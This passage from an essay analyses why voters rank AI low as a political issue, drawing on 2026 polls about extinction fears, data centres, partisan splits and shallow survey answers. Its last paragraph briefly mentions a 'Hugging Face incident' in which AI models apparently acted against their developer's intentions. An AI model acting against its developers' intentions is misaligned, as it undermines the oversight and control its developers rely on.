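People also distrust good news from the industry. According to Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, Blue Rose tested the message that AI's productivity would benefit everyone and got a net trust rating of −20, meaning that distrust outweighed trust by 20 points. The message that AI would not cause widespread job losses got −41. Someone who discounts both the industry's warnings and its reassurances therefore has no particular reason to be calm about AI.

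The larger problem is that this explanation doesn't apply to the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll who had already accepted that extinction was likely, whoever told them so, and still ranked other issues higher. The events of September also count slightly against it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, was hardly trying to sell its products, yet AI barely registered in Gallup's poll that month, though some of the interviews took place before he resigned.

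### Effects close to home

Jain offers a different explanation, that AI will remain a theoretical danger to voters until they see it affecting their own lives. He and his colleagues at The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. People seem to want protection where they can already see a threat, although decades of promises by American politicians to save factory jobs may also have affected the answer about manufacturing.

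Data centres fit the same pattern. Brookings describes public opinion of them as having shifted from cautious optimism to outright opposition, and the side against development won 40 of 41 local contests in November. Amanda Litman, who recruits Democrats to run for local office, said in WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* that data centres were the most tangible form of the threat people saw in AI, whether to their energy bills or their jobs. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants likewise rated immediate harms much more likely than catastrophic ones.

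People can also believe that AI has affected them or someone they know when it hasn't. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that, according to research, the real share of job losses from AI is lower. If people respond to what they think has happened to their friends, concern could spread faster than job losses.

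That 27% seems to count against the explanation, however. If more than a quarter of young adults believe that AI has cost them or someone they know a job, one would expect AI to rank high at least among them. Perhaps it does, or perhaps they name jobs or the cost of living instead and pollsters count those answers under the economy. Nobody seems to have published the figures that would settle this. The explanation would be hard to defend if people who blamed AI for a lost job were no more likely than others to name AI, or jobs, as a top problem.

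Even so, this explanation accounts better than distrust or habit for the quarter of voters who expect extinction and rank something else higher. In Wlezien's terms, AI may be very important to these voters but not yet much of a problem in their lives, whereas a rent increase is both important and a problem.

### No party to follow

Most voters don't study most issues, so they often learn what to think about a subject, and how much it matters, from the party they support. Parties mostly talk about subjects they disagree on. If Democrats and Republicans had the same view of AI, neither would gain much by raising it, and voters would hear little about it during a campaign.

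Until recently, concern about AI did not divide much along party lines. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found broad support for AI policy in both parties during the early years. It attributed this to the subject being new, with no established party positions or settled coalitions to defend. Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI, though they differed on whether to trust the US government to regulate it. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern. Demographic characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation.

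By 2026 the public was dividing along political lines over AI. In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the shares for September 2026 at 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. In the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats' opinions had since worsened while Republicans' had improved.

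The division may have causes beyond one president's policies. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by what they thought AI would do to prices, products and jobs, and found that these beliefs matched existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted the government to slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. The researchers concluded that a politician could easily exploit this difference.

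In 2024, a reader of Herd's essay *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* predicted that Republicans would come to favour faster AI development and Democrats would take up safety. Herd replied that he dreaded this, because public belief in climate change had fallen after the issue became partisan, even as the evidence for it grew. So far, conservatives' concern about AI has stayed level.

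If AI had ranked low because it lacked a party cue, it should have started to climb Gallup's list as liberals and conservatives moved apart, but by September it hadn't. A defender of this explanation could reply that voters had divided before candidates did. Nearly every candidate had turned against data centres by November, and Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict them. But terrorism in 2001 and the coronavirus in 2020 both reached the top of the list before the parties disagreed about them, so a party cue can't be necessary. It probably matters more for how long an issue stays on the list than for how it gets there.

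### Answers that cost nothing

Perhaps there is no puzzle, because many of the 27% don't really expect AI to kill them. Respondents have a few seconds to say whether AI is likely to end humanity, and their answer has no consequences for them. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, but 36% said the same of a global inability to have children, and 25% said it of an alien invasion. The figure for aliens suggests that not every such answer is a settled belief.

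The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people from the same sample examples of odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. The examples must have lowered the second set of answers, and the habit of thinking in whole percentages probably raised the first. With answers this far apart, most of these people can't have had a firm number in mind.

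Participants in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi may also have given little thought to human extinction. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the impact of AI's existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of its immediate risks, such as misinformation. Someone who had thought about extinction for long would probably have rated its impact higher.

If people answer questions about extinction without much thought, that would explain why expecting extinction hardly predicts ranking AI highly as an issue. But it can't be the full explanation, because even in YouGov's poll, far more people expected extinction from AI than from aliens. A sincere respondent might also expect extinction in 150 years and sensibly vote on the price of petrol. A pollster could separate these respondents from those who gave little thought to their answers by asking when people expect extinction, then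 asking the same people again some months later. If those who said "within ten years" gave the same answer again and ranked AI much higher than everyone else did, the answers would be more considered than they appear.

### If everyone agreed that AGI had arrived

The claims of 2026 were easy to ignore because specialists disputed them. If laboratories, their critics and university scientists all accepted some system as AGI, the explanations would make different predictions, which would mostly depend on how quickly the system changed people's lives.

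| Explanation | If AGI changes daily life slowly | If AGI disrupts many lives at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer problems take the attention | Passed over until other problems ease | Sudden rise, at the expense of other issues |
| People get used to gradual change | Passed over | Noticed, because there is no time to adjust |
| People discount interested sources | Noticed once independent experts agree | Noticed |
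| People respond to local and personal effects | Noticed town by town and job by job | Sudden rise |
| The parties give no cue | Passed over until a party takes it up | Slow rise until party leaders take sides |
| Answers about extinction are shallow | No clear prediction | No clear prediction, though weak opinions can move quickly |

Only the explanation that warnings come from sources with a stake in AI implies that agreement among experts would make much difference by itself. It is one of the weaker explanations, because it doesn't explain why voters who already believe the warnings rank other problems higher. Therefore, if experts agreed that AGI had arrived but it left most people's jobs, bills and neighbourhoods unchanged for a few years, it would probably attract a burst of news and then rank below inflation, as AI does now.

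The case for a sudden change in opinion is strongest if AI's effects come quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion in the United States. Polls had long shown that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that protected the right to abortion, but it was hard to tell from them how badly Republicans would suffer when the Court overturned it in 2022. "Opinion just collapsed," he said, and he expects something similar with AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care.

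The precedent supports a narrower conclusion than Jain draws from it. The Court's decision had immediate legal force, and clinics in several states stopped providing abortions the same day, whereas a declaration that AGI exists would not by itself shut anything down. The decision is more comparable to a later effect of AGI, such as a wave of redundancies in a single quarter. Polls on AI may predict the public's reaction to such an event as poorly as polls on abortion predicted the reaction to the decision, because they record how people feel about something most of them haven't yet experienced.

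An event can't change people's minds if they don't hear about it. By August 2026, the Hugging Face incident was the clearest case of AI models acting against their developer's intentions. Participants in Engagious's focus groups were appalled by it, but most had never heard of it until the moderator played the script.
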